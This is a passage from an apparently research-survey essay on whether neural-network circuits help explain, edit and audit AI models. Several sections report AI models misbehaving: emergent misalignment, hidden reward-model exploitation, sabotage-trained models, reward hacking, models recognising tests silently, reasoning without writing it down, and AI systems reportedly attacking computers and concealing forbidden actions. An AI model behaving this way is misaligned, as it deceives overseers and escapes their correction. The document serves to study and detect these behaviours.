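For these biographies, knowing how the classifier worked was probably unnecessary. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a critical follow-up from 2025, showed that much simpler methods also work. One was to delete pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and train a new classifier on the same male professors and female nurses. The new classifier reached 93.7% accuracy on the balanced set and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. Those results used an earlier layer of Pythia than the original study did; at the original layer, accuracy was 86.5%.

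The same researchers found that ten of the 55 features accounted for most of the effect. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for removing all 55. The ten came from the start of the model, after it has converted each token into numbers but before it combines them. So the circuit largely explained how the classifier worked by showing that it responded to words like "she", which someone could also have discovered by changing those words.

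*SHIFT relies on token-level features* treats this as a criticism of the test more than of the method. Deleting words requires someone to suspect gender in advance, whereas people who inspect features can find a signal they weren't looking for. But anyone who noticed that the training set had only male professors and female nurses would have suspected gender immediately. So the experiment shows that a circuit can answer a why-question, but it doesn't show that a circuit was needed to answer this one.

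Later work has made such tests larger and easier to run without settling whether they are necessary. *SAEBench* (2025) automates SHIFT to measure how well an autoencoder separates two concepts, and uses product reviews as well as biographies. Shan and Mueller (2025) removed features from the larger Gemma-2-9B and reduced its stereotypes about race, gender and professions without making it worse at recognising demographic groups from names. Choosing features by their estimated effect on the output worked better for those stereotypes, while choosing them by correlation worked better for bias about education.

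Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the profession test on models up to the size of Gemma-2-9B and got comparable accuracy with much less computation. Their method runs the model on many texts and uses regression to find which features predict which others. They say it aims to recover which components influence one another, not the exact causal effect of each connection. But relying on regression recreates the lender's problem inside the network. If two features always rose and fell together, regression could not determine which one the classifier used, whereas switching them off one at a time could.

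Another option is to change the environment instead of the network. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) uses the same biographies but trains classifiers on two collections with different proportions of men and women in each profession. The test set reverses the usual association, so a classifier that relies on gender makes systematic errors. The lender could do something similar with records from a second town, where some well-paid people live in the poor district. This is looking out in Zednik's sense, and it works as long as such a town exists. The study also confirms that the biographies are easy to classify, since words specific to each profession were such strong clues that the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the training examples to make gender a competitive one.

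Cases where nobody can find such a town motivated SHIFT. *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers* (Marks, 2024) defines two classifiers as behaviourally identical on a set of inputs if they give the same answer to every one. In the hard version of the problem, researchers have no task inputs on which the classifiers disagree. In the relaxed version, they have such inputs but don't know the right answers. Those inputs would be enough to answer the why-question about the loan assessors, because a well-paid Dockside applicant reveals which assessor uses income even if nobody knows whether that applicant will repay. But without the right answers, they wouldn't show which assessor is more accurate.

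Marks's own example is much harder. One classifier identifies true statements, another identifies statements that smart humans believe, and the two agree on everything that humans judge correctly. Marks expects SHIFT to fail here because people currently interpret features by looking at which inputs activate them and which outputs they promote. A feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to smart humans" would be active on the same easy statements, so the researchers would face the same ambiguity about the features as about the classifiers.

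A commenter on *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers* raised a similar doubt about the biographies. The researchers had interpreted the features using a large collection of ordinary text, which presumably mentions some male nurses, so cases like those they had excluded may have helped them. Marks replied that the training biographies alone would probably have been enough to recognise a feature for female pronouns. The biographies could not have ruled out a feature that responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but Marks considers that hypothesis "a bit of a crazy" one.

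As a remedy, Marks proposes interpreting a feature by its role in circuits, meaning which other features influence it and which ones it influences. Another comment on the post gives an example of what this could reveal. If a classifier of true statements relied on a feature for how smart the asker is, and used it to choose the answer and not just the wording, that would be a warning sign even if every answer so far had been true.

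## Do circuits help developers change a system?

Zednik assigns how-questions to software developers because the answers should let them intervene in a system. Researchers did this when they switched off the units that caused flaws in generated pictures. A circuit doesn't help hardware engineers, who ask where-questions, because it contains no information about chips.

Developers can know the mechanism behind a behaviour, meaning the intermediate states and steps that produce it, without being able to change the behaviour predictably. Wang and colleagues knew which heads in GPT-2 small copied the right name, but switching those heads off didn't stop the copying. Developers can also change a behaviour predictably without knowing its mechanism, by adding a line to the prompt or training the network further. Circuits help developers to the extent that knowing the mechanism gives them better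 control over the behaviour than they could get with less effort.

### Editing a fact where the model doesn't store it

Researchers first studied this question closely by editing facts in language models. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where a model stores facts such as which city the Space Needle is in. They then used an editing method called ROME to write false facts into the model at a layer chosen from the average tracing results. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that they had found where the facts were stored.

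Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked the connection fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. To trace a fact, they added random noise to the model's representation of the subject, so that it no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original MLP activations in five neighbouring layers and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

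*tracing effect = (probability after restoring − probability with noise) ÷ (original probability − probability with noise)*

In the Space Needle example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 originally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.40, the tracing effect at those layers would be 0.399 ÷ 0.922, or 43%.

Next, they used ROME to change the weights of a single MLP so that the model would give a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by the increase in that answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. An edit that raised the probability from 0.01 to 0.90 would score 0.89 ÷ 0.99, or about 90%.

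Edits did not work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects, although they should have if knowing where a fact is helps with editing it. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was close to zero at most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%.

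Those two percentages make the result look more dramatic than it is. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. The weak results at the last layer probably account for much of what the choice of layer explained. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more variation for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most informative when the goal was to make the model give the right answer to a noised prompt, which copies the tracing procedure and has little practical use.

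Hase and colleagues suggest this is because many layers could store a given fact and some of them do. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer may be able to override what several others contribute. They did not test this explanation. They also credit tracing with the useful discovery that the last token of the subject plays an important part in recalling a fact, and ROME does work better on average when it targets that token. Their experiments used short English prompts and models no larger than GPT-J.

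The result also casts doubt on using a successful edit to confirm a location. In 2025, Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch found that carefully optimised edits at randomly chosen places in a model could change its behaviour as effectively as training the whole model. If an edit works almost anywhere, its success at the suspected place is weak evidence that the place is special.

However, causal tracing yields only a location in the network, so Hase and colleagues tested whether knowing a location helps developers change a model. They didn't test whether an answer to the how-question would help. Phillip Guo and colleagues came closer to testing that in 2024. They compared edits to parts that strongly affect a model's output with edits to parts that researchers had identified as looking up what the model knows about a subject. Edits to the lookup parts held up better when the format of the question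 changed, had fewer side effects, and made the removed knowledge harder for the model to relearn. This is probably the best evidence so far that knowing what a part does can improve an edit when knowing its location doesn't.

### Can a developer set one variable inside the network?

In Zednik's account, a developer has to find and change the variables between input and output, and one half of the MIB benchmark tests almost exactly that. Mueller and colleagues start from a hypothesis about a variable the model uses, such as the carried 1 in addition, and compare methods for finding the activations that hold it. While the model adds 17 and 25, the researchers replace only the candidate activations with those from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If they have found the carried 1 and nothing else, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

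For multiple-choice questions in school science, the variable is the position of the right answer among the four choices. The score is the percentage of swaps that lead to the predicted answer. These are averages over the layers of each model, with the best layer in brackets:

| Method | Answer position, Gemma-2 2B | Answer position, Llama-3.1 8B | Carried 1, Gemma-2 2B | Carried 1, Llama-3.1 8B |
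|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for this variable | 76 (88) | 74 (84) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 63 (80) | 69 (82) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 54 (70) | 55 (67) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |

A developer could use a method with 88% accuracy, at least if occasional failures were acceptable. But for the carried 1, even the best method in the best layer missed the predicted answer about a third of the time. These models may not add by carrying, or the method may have failed to find the right variable. The benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations, and neither can a developer who gets a low score.

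Features from sparse autoencoders were disappointing as a means of changing these variables. They did worse than neurons in most of the comparisons and at most marginally better in the rest. Some of the limits come from the tools. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a competition based on MIB, reports that entrants improved substantially on this half of the benchmark by training methods that can pick up non-linear patterns.

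The other half ranks methods for finding whole circuits. Its main score is the average gap between a circuit's faithfulness and 100%, across circuits ranging from almost nothing to the full network. A score of 0 is perfect. On difficult science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, the best method scored 0.18 and randomly chosen circuits scored 0.74. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the best method scored 0.02 and random circuits scored 0.75.

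These are good results, but a developer usually wants a short list of parts to change, and the score gives small circuits very little weight. Circuits that keep more than a fifth of the connections make up four-fifths of the range of sizes. A circuit with 1% of the connections could fail completely and add only about 0.01 to the score.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

MIB compares different methods for looking inside a network, but a developer can also change a model without looking inside it. They usually do this by writing an instruction in the prompt or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour they want.

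*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning with steering, in which developers change a model's activations while it runs, for instance by strengthening the feature for a concept they want it to mention. On the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of the language model Gemma-2, prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Features from sparse autoencoders were not competitive at steering or at detecting concepts. One of the best ways to detect a concept was to average the activations for texts that contain it and subtract the average for texts that don't.

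Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this was partly unfair to the autoencoders. When they used labelled examples to choose and name the features, steering came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes fewer computing resources. Developers can therefore use the features to steer a model, but relying on labelled examples gives up one advantage of autoencoders, which is that they find features without labels. A developer who has labelled examples could often fine-tune on them instead. Another of Jørgensen and Hansen's findings may matter more to someone who wants to understand the model. Even when they chose features only for interpretability, steering with a feature tended to produce what its label described, to a surprising degree.

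Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025 on a more practical task, recognising harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, which are weighted sums of a model's activations that researchers fit to labelled examples. The probes did better and took little compute to run. Partly because of this, the team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders.

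In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) at first found autoencoders promising for spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, but then got similar results with simpler methods. They add in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the baselines in difficult conditions. They also doubt that the usual measure of progress, how accurately an autoencoder reproduces a model's activations, is a good guide to its usefulness. A simpler method also did well with the biography classifiers, where deleting pronouns worked about as well as removing features.

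These comparisons test features one at a time or in small groups, so they don't directly test circuits. A description of how features interact might be more useful than the features themselves. The comparisons also assume that the developer already knows what to look for, because a developer has to notice a fault before writing an instruction against it or collecting labelled examples of it.

### The feature behind emergent misalignment

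Few developers would have looked for emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in early 2025. They showed that fine-tuning a model to do something narrow, such as write insecure code without saying it is insecure, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, for example by giving malicious advice. To find out why, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI ran a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o before and after such fine-tuning, looked for the features that had become most active, and steered the model with them.

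In ordinary text, the feature with the strongest effect responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models made such answers rarer. Its activity also helped predict which fine-tuned models would be misaligned.

The relevant baseline is further fine-tuning, which was hard to beat. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore a misaligned model, and in one case 120 examples of secure code were enough. A developer who only wanted to repair the model would not have needed the feature.

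The feature gave them an explanation of how the fault had spread. Training on bad code had apparently strengthened a kind of character that the model had already learned from its original training text, and a character like that misbehaves on many subjects. A developer can watch the feature during later training runs and might catch the problem before anyone has thought of the right test question. This is useful knowledge about a mechanism, but it is far from a circuit because it identifies one intermediate state and leaves out most of the steps before and after it.

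### Can AI agents explain circuits?

Developers do without circuits partly because people still have to do the laborious work of figuring out what each part does. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tried to use AI agents for this work.

Khan and colleagues needed circuits with known explanations, so they used small transformers that other researchers had built from short programs. A compiler turns each program into a transformer, and retraining then makes the weights look more natural while keeping each step in its place. For example, one program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". In its transformer, an MLP marks every "x" and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. The set has 84 circuits with 163 components, and Khan and colleagues wrote down the role of every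 component.

The agent receives a circuit and examples of its inputs and outputs. It inspects the activations of one component, proposes a role for it, writes code to test this by intervening on the component, and tries again if the test fails. At the end it assigns the component to one of five types and describes in words the component's role and what the whole circuit does.

Khan and colleagues ran this procedure with four language models:

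| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components assigned to the right type | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of the descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Circuits whose task the agent identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Always guessing the most common type would get 44% of the components right, so the agents did learn something from their experiments. But the three stronger models identified the task much better than their descriptions of the parts would suggest. The agents had seen inputs and outputs and could have worked out some of the tasks from those alone, which would answer the what-question. The description score is closer to what a developer needs, and even the best agent got only 0.59. Two language models graded each description, and the researchers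 kept the lower grade. On a sample of 17 components, these grades agreed substantially with human grades.

The stronger agents usually proposed sensible roles. They went wrong more often when testing them, through incomplete plans, failed code, or unresolved hypotheses. These failures are worrying because a plausible but poorly tested description could lead a developer to the wrong part of the model.

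Khan and colleagues also tried two of the agents on a circuit from an ordinary language model, Llama-3 8B, that adds three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of its ten components correctly. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. This is encouraging, since the artificial circuits average only two components each. However, the agents may have remembered some of the answer from published work on the Llama circuit. The researchers left the indirect-object circuit out of their benchmark because of the same risk. Newer models would probably score higher on all of these circuits. Nobody has yet measured whether a developer given such an explanation repairs the model any better.

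### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, one of the groups most committed to full explanation, announced that it had turned to other work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly been trying to break models into interpretable components and describe how these interact. In Zednik's terms, it wanted complete answers to how-questions. It now favours research that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

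Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the company's developers had more urgent questions. They rely partly on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, so developers who only read the text may miss more. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. After such an incident, developers have to work out what the model was "thinking" and which circumstances led it to act, and then explain this to the public.

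One of the team's newer tools translates activations into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If it succeeds, the description must have carried much of the activation's information. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model took a situation to be a test and didn't mention it. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true, which is an obvious weakness. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

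Such a description covers an intermediate state and leaves out the transitions, so it answers at most half of a how-question. That may be enough for monitoring. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, describes a similar case in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). It found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, where a model earns its reward by cheating on the task, and built probes that detect the signal while the model is running. An engineer can use these probes to stop a task without knowing how the model came to cheat.

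Google DeepMind's team had made much the same shift a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it can solve directly and measure. One example shows when it is worth working inside a model even without an explanation. Anthropic wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising that it was being tested. A developer would normally fine-tune the model or improve the data, but that requires realistic tests, which are very hard to construct. Steering doesn't depend on such tests in the same way. The paper acknowledges that the main result was an application rather than a gain in understanding.

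This suggests that Zednik's entry for developers needs two changes. First, many of their tasks require a way to change the system's behaviour or a warning sign, not the full sequence of steps. Second, when developers investigate an incident, they ask which features of the situation or the training produced the behaviour. The question about the situation is a detailed what-question, which Zednik assigns to operators, and the question about training falls outside the four questions.

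The change of priorities is weaker evidence about whether a full explanation would help developers. Both teams were deciding how to spend the next few years, and a valuable project can still take too long. In the Goodfire essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that reaching a full explanation may not take so long. Researchers turned to autoencoders because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. The best-known example responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes much of this mixing to design faults in InceptionV1, an early image network. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary design improvements, with the same network size and training data.

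The essay presents this as a working hypothesis. If it holds for language models, researchers could study the neurons directly and avoid the errors a substitute network introduces. Developers would still have to check for each fault whether changing those neurons works better than a few hundred examples of good behaviour.

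## Can an auditor rely on a circuit as evidence?

A developer who uses a circuit to guide a repair soon learns whether the circuit was useful by seeing whether the repair works. An auditor seldom gets such feedback, and other people rely on her findings without repeating her work. At a minimum, a second competent auditor who examined the same system should reach the same finding. Circuit studies may not meet this requirement, because researchers must make many choices to find a circuit and don't all make the same ones.

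### One model, 15,840 analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much these choices matter for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, where the model has to pick the right one of two names. Mahale varied seven choices and took every option from published work:

- the method for scoring connections (seven options)
- what replaces the connections outside the circuit, such as zeros or averages (seven)
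- the partner prompts that supply replacement values (four)
- the measure of success (four)
- the threshold that determines the circuit's size (three)
- the wording of the prompts (two)
- the random sample of prompts (five)

Two of the replacement methods don't use partner prompts, so the choices of replacement method and partner prompts give 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations, and the full grid has 7 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 18,480 analyses. One scoring method crashed every time, and Mahale did not repair it because the software was part of what the study was testing. Of the remaining 15,840 analyses, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold and 8,279 did not.

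A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim like those a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. In the main version, each claim combines the layers that dominate the circuit (early, middle or late) with the circuit's size (sparse, moderate or distributed), so there are nine possible claims.

Mahale's main statistic is the flip rate, the share of pairs of analyses that lead to different claims. Suppose ten auditors examine a model. Five conclude that the early layers are responsible, three say the late layers and two say the middle layers. Ten auditors make 45 pairs. The five agree with one another in 10 pairs, the three in 3 pairs and the two in 1 pair, so 14 pairs agree and 31 disagree. The flip rate is 31 ÷ 45, or 69%. In general, if *N* is the number of analyses and *n* is the number that yield a particular claim:

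*flip rate = 1 − (sum of n(n − 1) over all claims) ÷ (N(N − 1))*

For GPT-2 small the flip rate was 73.2%, so two auditors who picked their settings at random from this grid would disagree nearly three times out of four. That is not far below the 88.9% that nine equally common claims would give. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the analyses, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%.

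Mahale also proposes a rule for when such evidence is consistent enough to file. A claim is "filable" at a given tolerance if the most common claim accounts for at least 100% minus the tolerance, so a tolerance of 5% requires a share of 95%, and a tolerance of 20% requires 80%. The most common claim had a share of 50% among the ten auditors and 41.1% among the GPT-2 analyses, so both fail at either tolerance. A cruder version with only two possible claims also fails, at 72.9%. To apply the rule, a company would list every setting that a competent analyst could defend, publish the program that turns circuits into claims, and report how many of the analyses agree. The regulator would not have to decide which settings are correct.

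The rule is practical but has gaps. As written, it depends only on the most common claim's share, so it should also require the company to file that claim and not a rival one. It favours vague claims, since a program that returned "this behaviour involves attention heads" for every circuit would always pass. The rule can exclude unstable evidence, but a claim that passes may still be wrong if all the accepted methods have the same fault.

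### How much of the disagreement is about size?

Mahale checked whether a simple standard would solve the problem, and compared the circuits with random ones:

| Pairs compared | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% |
| Same replacement method | 70.1% |
| Same measure of success | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, claim names only the layers | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |
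| Random circuits of the same size, claim names only the layers | 38.2% |

The measure of success mattered more than the other six choices, but most pairs still disagreed when it was held fixed. Circuit size, which follows from the other choices, mattered much more. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, and three-fifths had either 10 or 10,000. Much of the 73.2% disagreement therefore comes from comparing tiny circuits with huge ones. Mahale regards the two most common claims as contradictory, but a ten-connection circuit in the late layers could be part of a 10,000-connection circuit that lies mostly in the early layers.

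However, the averages at equal size understate the remaining problem because they include circuits with 5,000 and 10,000 connections. Within each of those sizes, every circuit led to the same claim, so no pairs disagreed. At every smaller size, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed. An auditor who insisted on circuits of exactly 200 connections would still face a flip rate of 51%.

The comparison with random circuits shows that circuit searches do find something. With 20 connections, the flip rate was 34% for the circuits Mahale found and 66% for random ones. When the circuits aren't matched for size, random ones look steadier than real ones, at 67.7%, but only because a large random selection touches every component and always leads to the same claim.

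A competent auditor might not defend all of these analyses. The circuits' accuracy rose with their size, from 51%, which is about what guessing between two names would give, to 95%. A third of the circuits had only ten connections. An auditor would probably discard circuits that couldn't do the task, and a study restricted to the rest might find more agreement, though perhaps not much more, because circuits with 2,000 connections still disagreed in 57% of pairs.

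The claims are also about locations in the network. "Late layers, sparse" doesn't explain how the network does the task, because it leaves out the algorithm. Two auditors could disagree about the layers and still both conclude that GPT-2 small finds the repeated name and avoids it, though Mahale did not test whether they would.

Finally, the results come from one small model and one task. Larger models have more layers and components, which could raise or lower the flip rate. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160m, which has a different architecture. The plan defines what would count as a successful replication. No result seems to have appeared yet.

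### Different circuits, possibly one mechanism

Two auditors could disagree about how a network works even if neither made a mistake. Méloux and colleagues showed this for a tiny network, in which many circuits computed the same function perfectly and one circuit could have several interpretations. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit for the indirect-object task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each circuit on its own scored the right name higher than the wrong one every time. They also found a circuit with just three connections, and when they banned any one of them, the search still found another good circuit.

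Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many different mechanisms for the same task, with few connections in common. Another possibility is that their search, which could keep any of some 32,000 connections, assembled small networks that do the task whether or not the model normally works that way. One of their results supports this possibility. When they removed the first circuit, the rest of the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, even though it still contained 93% of the connections in the second circuit, which performed perfectly alone. So a circuit's performance in isolation can be a poor guide to what its connections do alongside others.

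The same question arises for groups of neurons. Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons did not. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined how much of such a group is necessary. Using similar questions and three smaller models, Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and tested all 4,096 subsets. Overwriting the whole group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident and in 4 of the other 13, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

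Yavuz also describes a test that could mislead auditors. In a small model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The model's answers depended on the selected neurons, but Yavuz found no sign that these neurons carried information about any particular city. Their activations were nearly the same for every capital question, so swapping in activations from other capital questions barely changed the answers. An auditor who made only the usual comparison with random neurons would miss this, and might conclude that the selected neurons hold what the model knows about each capital.

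Two auditors with different circuits may still have found the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that this is true of their 75 circuits for copying tasks. Connections that the search selected for rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model but the smallest, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pairing, depending on a cue. The tests detected the difference in all six models that demonstrably used different parts for copying and recall. They advise repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select.

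Mahale rejects this defence for the GPT-2 circuits. If they were interchangeable, they should get the same sentences right. Two circuits matched on 60.3% of sentences, meaning that both were right or both were wrong. But circuits with their levels of accuracy would match on about 59.7% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, expresses the difference as a fraction of the largest one possible:

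*kappa = (0.603 − 0.597) ÷ (1 − 0.597) ≈ 0.015*

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, so 0.015 is almost nothing.

These findings are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the words, using one search method with fixed settings for each model, whereas Mahale also changed the methods. Some of Mahale's circuits also performed close to chance, and two circuits with random outputs will not agree more often than chance. Auditors with different circuits therefore can't assume that they have found the same mechanism, but they can test this by running both circuits on the same new inputs and comparing the mistakes.

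### Guarantees and standards

Circuits can be fairly repeatable when everyone uses the same method. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit, reports searches with three random seeds for each of twelve combinations of model and task. Circuits from different seeds overlapped by 80% to 92% on average, counting whole components instead of connections. Every circuit also did better than a random one of the same size. But auditors would have to agree on how to test circuits as well as how to find them. All twelve circuits scored at least 0.91 out of 1 on one measure of quality, while their scores on another ranged from 0.24 to 1.00.

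However, Méloux and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), found that a new sample of prompts or a small change in settings often produced a substantially different circuit. They recommend that researchers repeat their searches on resampled data and report how stable the results are. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced the variation between samples with a better scoring method, but rewording the prompts still changed the circuit. When GPT-2 small had to match verbs to singular or plural subjects, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different wordings. An auditor who tests a single wording may have evidence about that wording only, and nobody can test every way of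 phrasing a task.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee. They run a search many times, each time on a random selection of the examples. A component goes into the circuit if it appears in more than a chosen share of the runs, and stays out if it is missing from more than that share. Otherwise they make no decision about it. They prove that, with high confidence, the decisions they do make will survive a certain number of changes to the examples, where a change means adding, removing or replacing one:

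*number of changes = log(1.5 − required share) ÷ log(chance of leaving out each example), rounded down*

For instance, if each run leaves out an example with 90% probability and a component must appear in more than 95% of runs, the formula gives log 0.55 ÷ log 0.9, or about 5.7, so the decisions hold for any five changes. The certified circuits were also smaller than ordinary ones. On language tasks they used up to 80% fewer connections and were at least as accurate.

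The guarantee holds only if both auditors use the same search algorithm and settings. It would have done little to reduce the disagreement in Mahale's grid, where the sample of prompts mattered less than any other choice. Keeping the sample the same lowered the flip rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

Shared standards could cover more of the choices. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network. A third study later concluded that both were partly right but could not be compared directly because of their methods. The first two studies disagreed about the mechanism itself, which is more troubling for an auditor than a disagreement about layers.

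Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time, and experts would gradually turn these into guidelines. Their example guidelines are sensible but general. They suggest that researchers check that an explanation disappears when they apply the method to a random model, and that anyone using activation patching try several sets of prompts and report how the results vary. A precedent is MIAME, a list of the minimum details biologists should report about experiments that measure gene activity. Mahale's figures suggest that an effective standard would have to fix several choices together, since fixing any one of the seven left a flip rate of at least 59%. Someone would also have to show that the prescribed settings give correct answers, because auditors who follow the same rule will agree even if the rule is bad.

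### Auditing games

Repeatability matters less when an auditor is looking for a hidden fault, because she can often demonstrate the fault in the model's behaviour once she has found it. Researchers study this kind of search with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden property and another team tries to discover it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game with four teams. Their model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it might add an irrelevant film recommendation because it had learned that reward models score them highly. Three of the four teams discovered the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The tools in the 2025 study included sparse autoencoders, which yield individual features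 rather than circuits, and simpler methods that need only the model's text. When the researchers had the model continue a third-person passage about an assistant, 11.4% of the samples revealed something about the flaws.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. After they trained it to keep its secret, the text-only methods they tried failed almost completely. An autoencoder did better. One of its features became active when the model exploited several different flaws. In the original Llama model, though, this feature had mainly responded to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so its meaning was not obvious. The researchers didn't run an auditing game, so they can't say whether the feature would have led a team to the secret.

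*AuditBench* is a larger comparison, for which Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone, and 58.0% with the best set-up, in which a second AI system wrote many openings for the model to continue as plain text.

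Tools that examine a model's internals did worse than the best text-based ones. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models where they helped most, and lowered it on the models trained most thoroughly in concealment. Autoencoders made little difference overall but were useful in some cases. For one group of models, the agent detected a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs when it had only chat. It detected the bias in 8 runs when it had autoencoder features, and in 15 when a second AI system wrote the inputs. In another case, the features pointed to programming contests, a strong clue that the model was cheating on coding tests, but the agent didn't follow it up. Some of the shortfall may therefore be due to the agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. A stronger model might make better use of the same evidence.

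*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing game at Anthropic with three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of test conversations, but its scores and reports exposed only one saboteur because averaging hid the evidence against the other two. A human researcher who read the most suspicious transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours. The evidence came entirely from the models' behaviour, and this was an easy version of the task because nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal anything.

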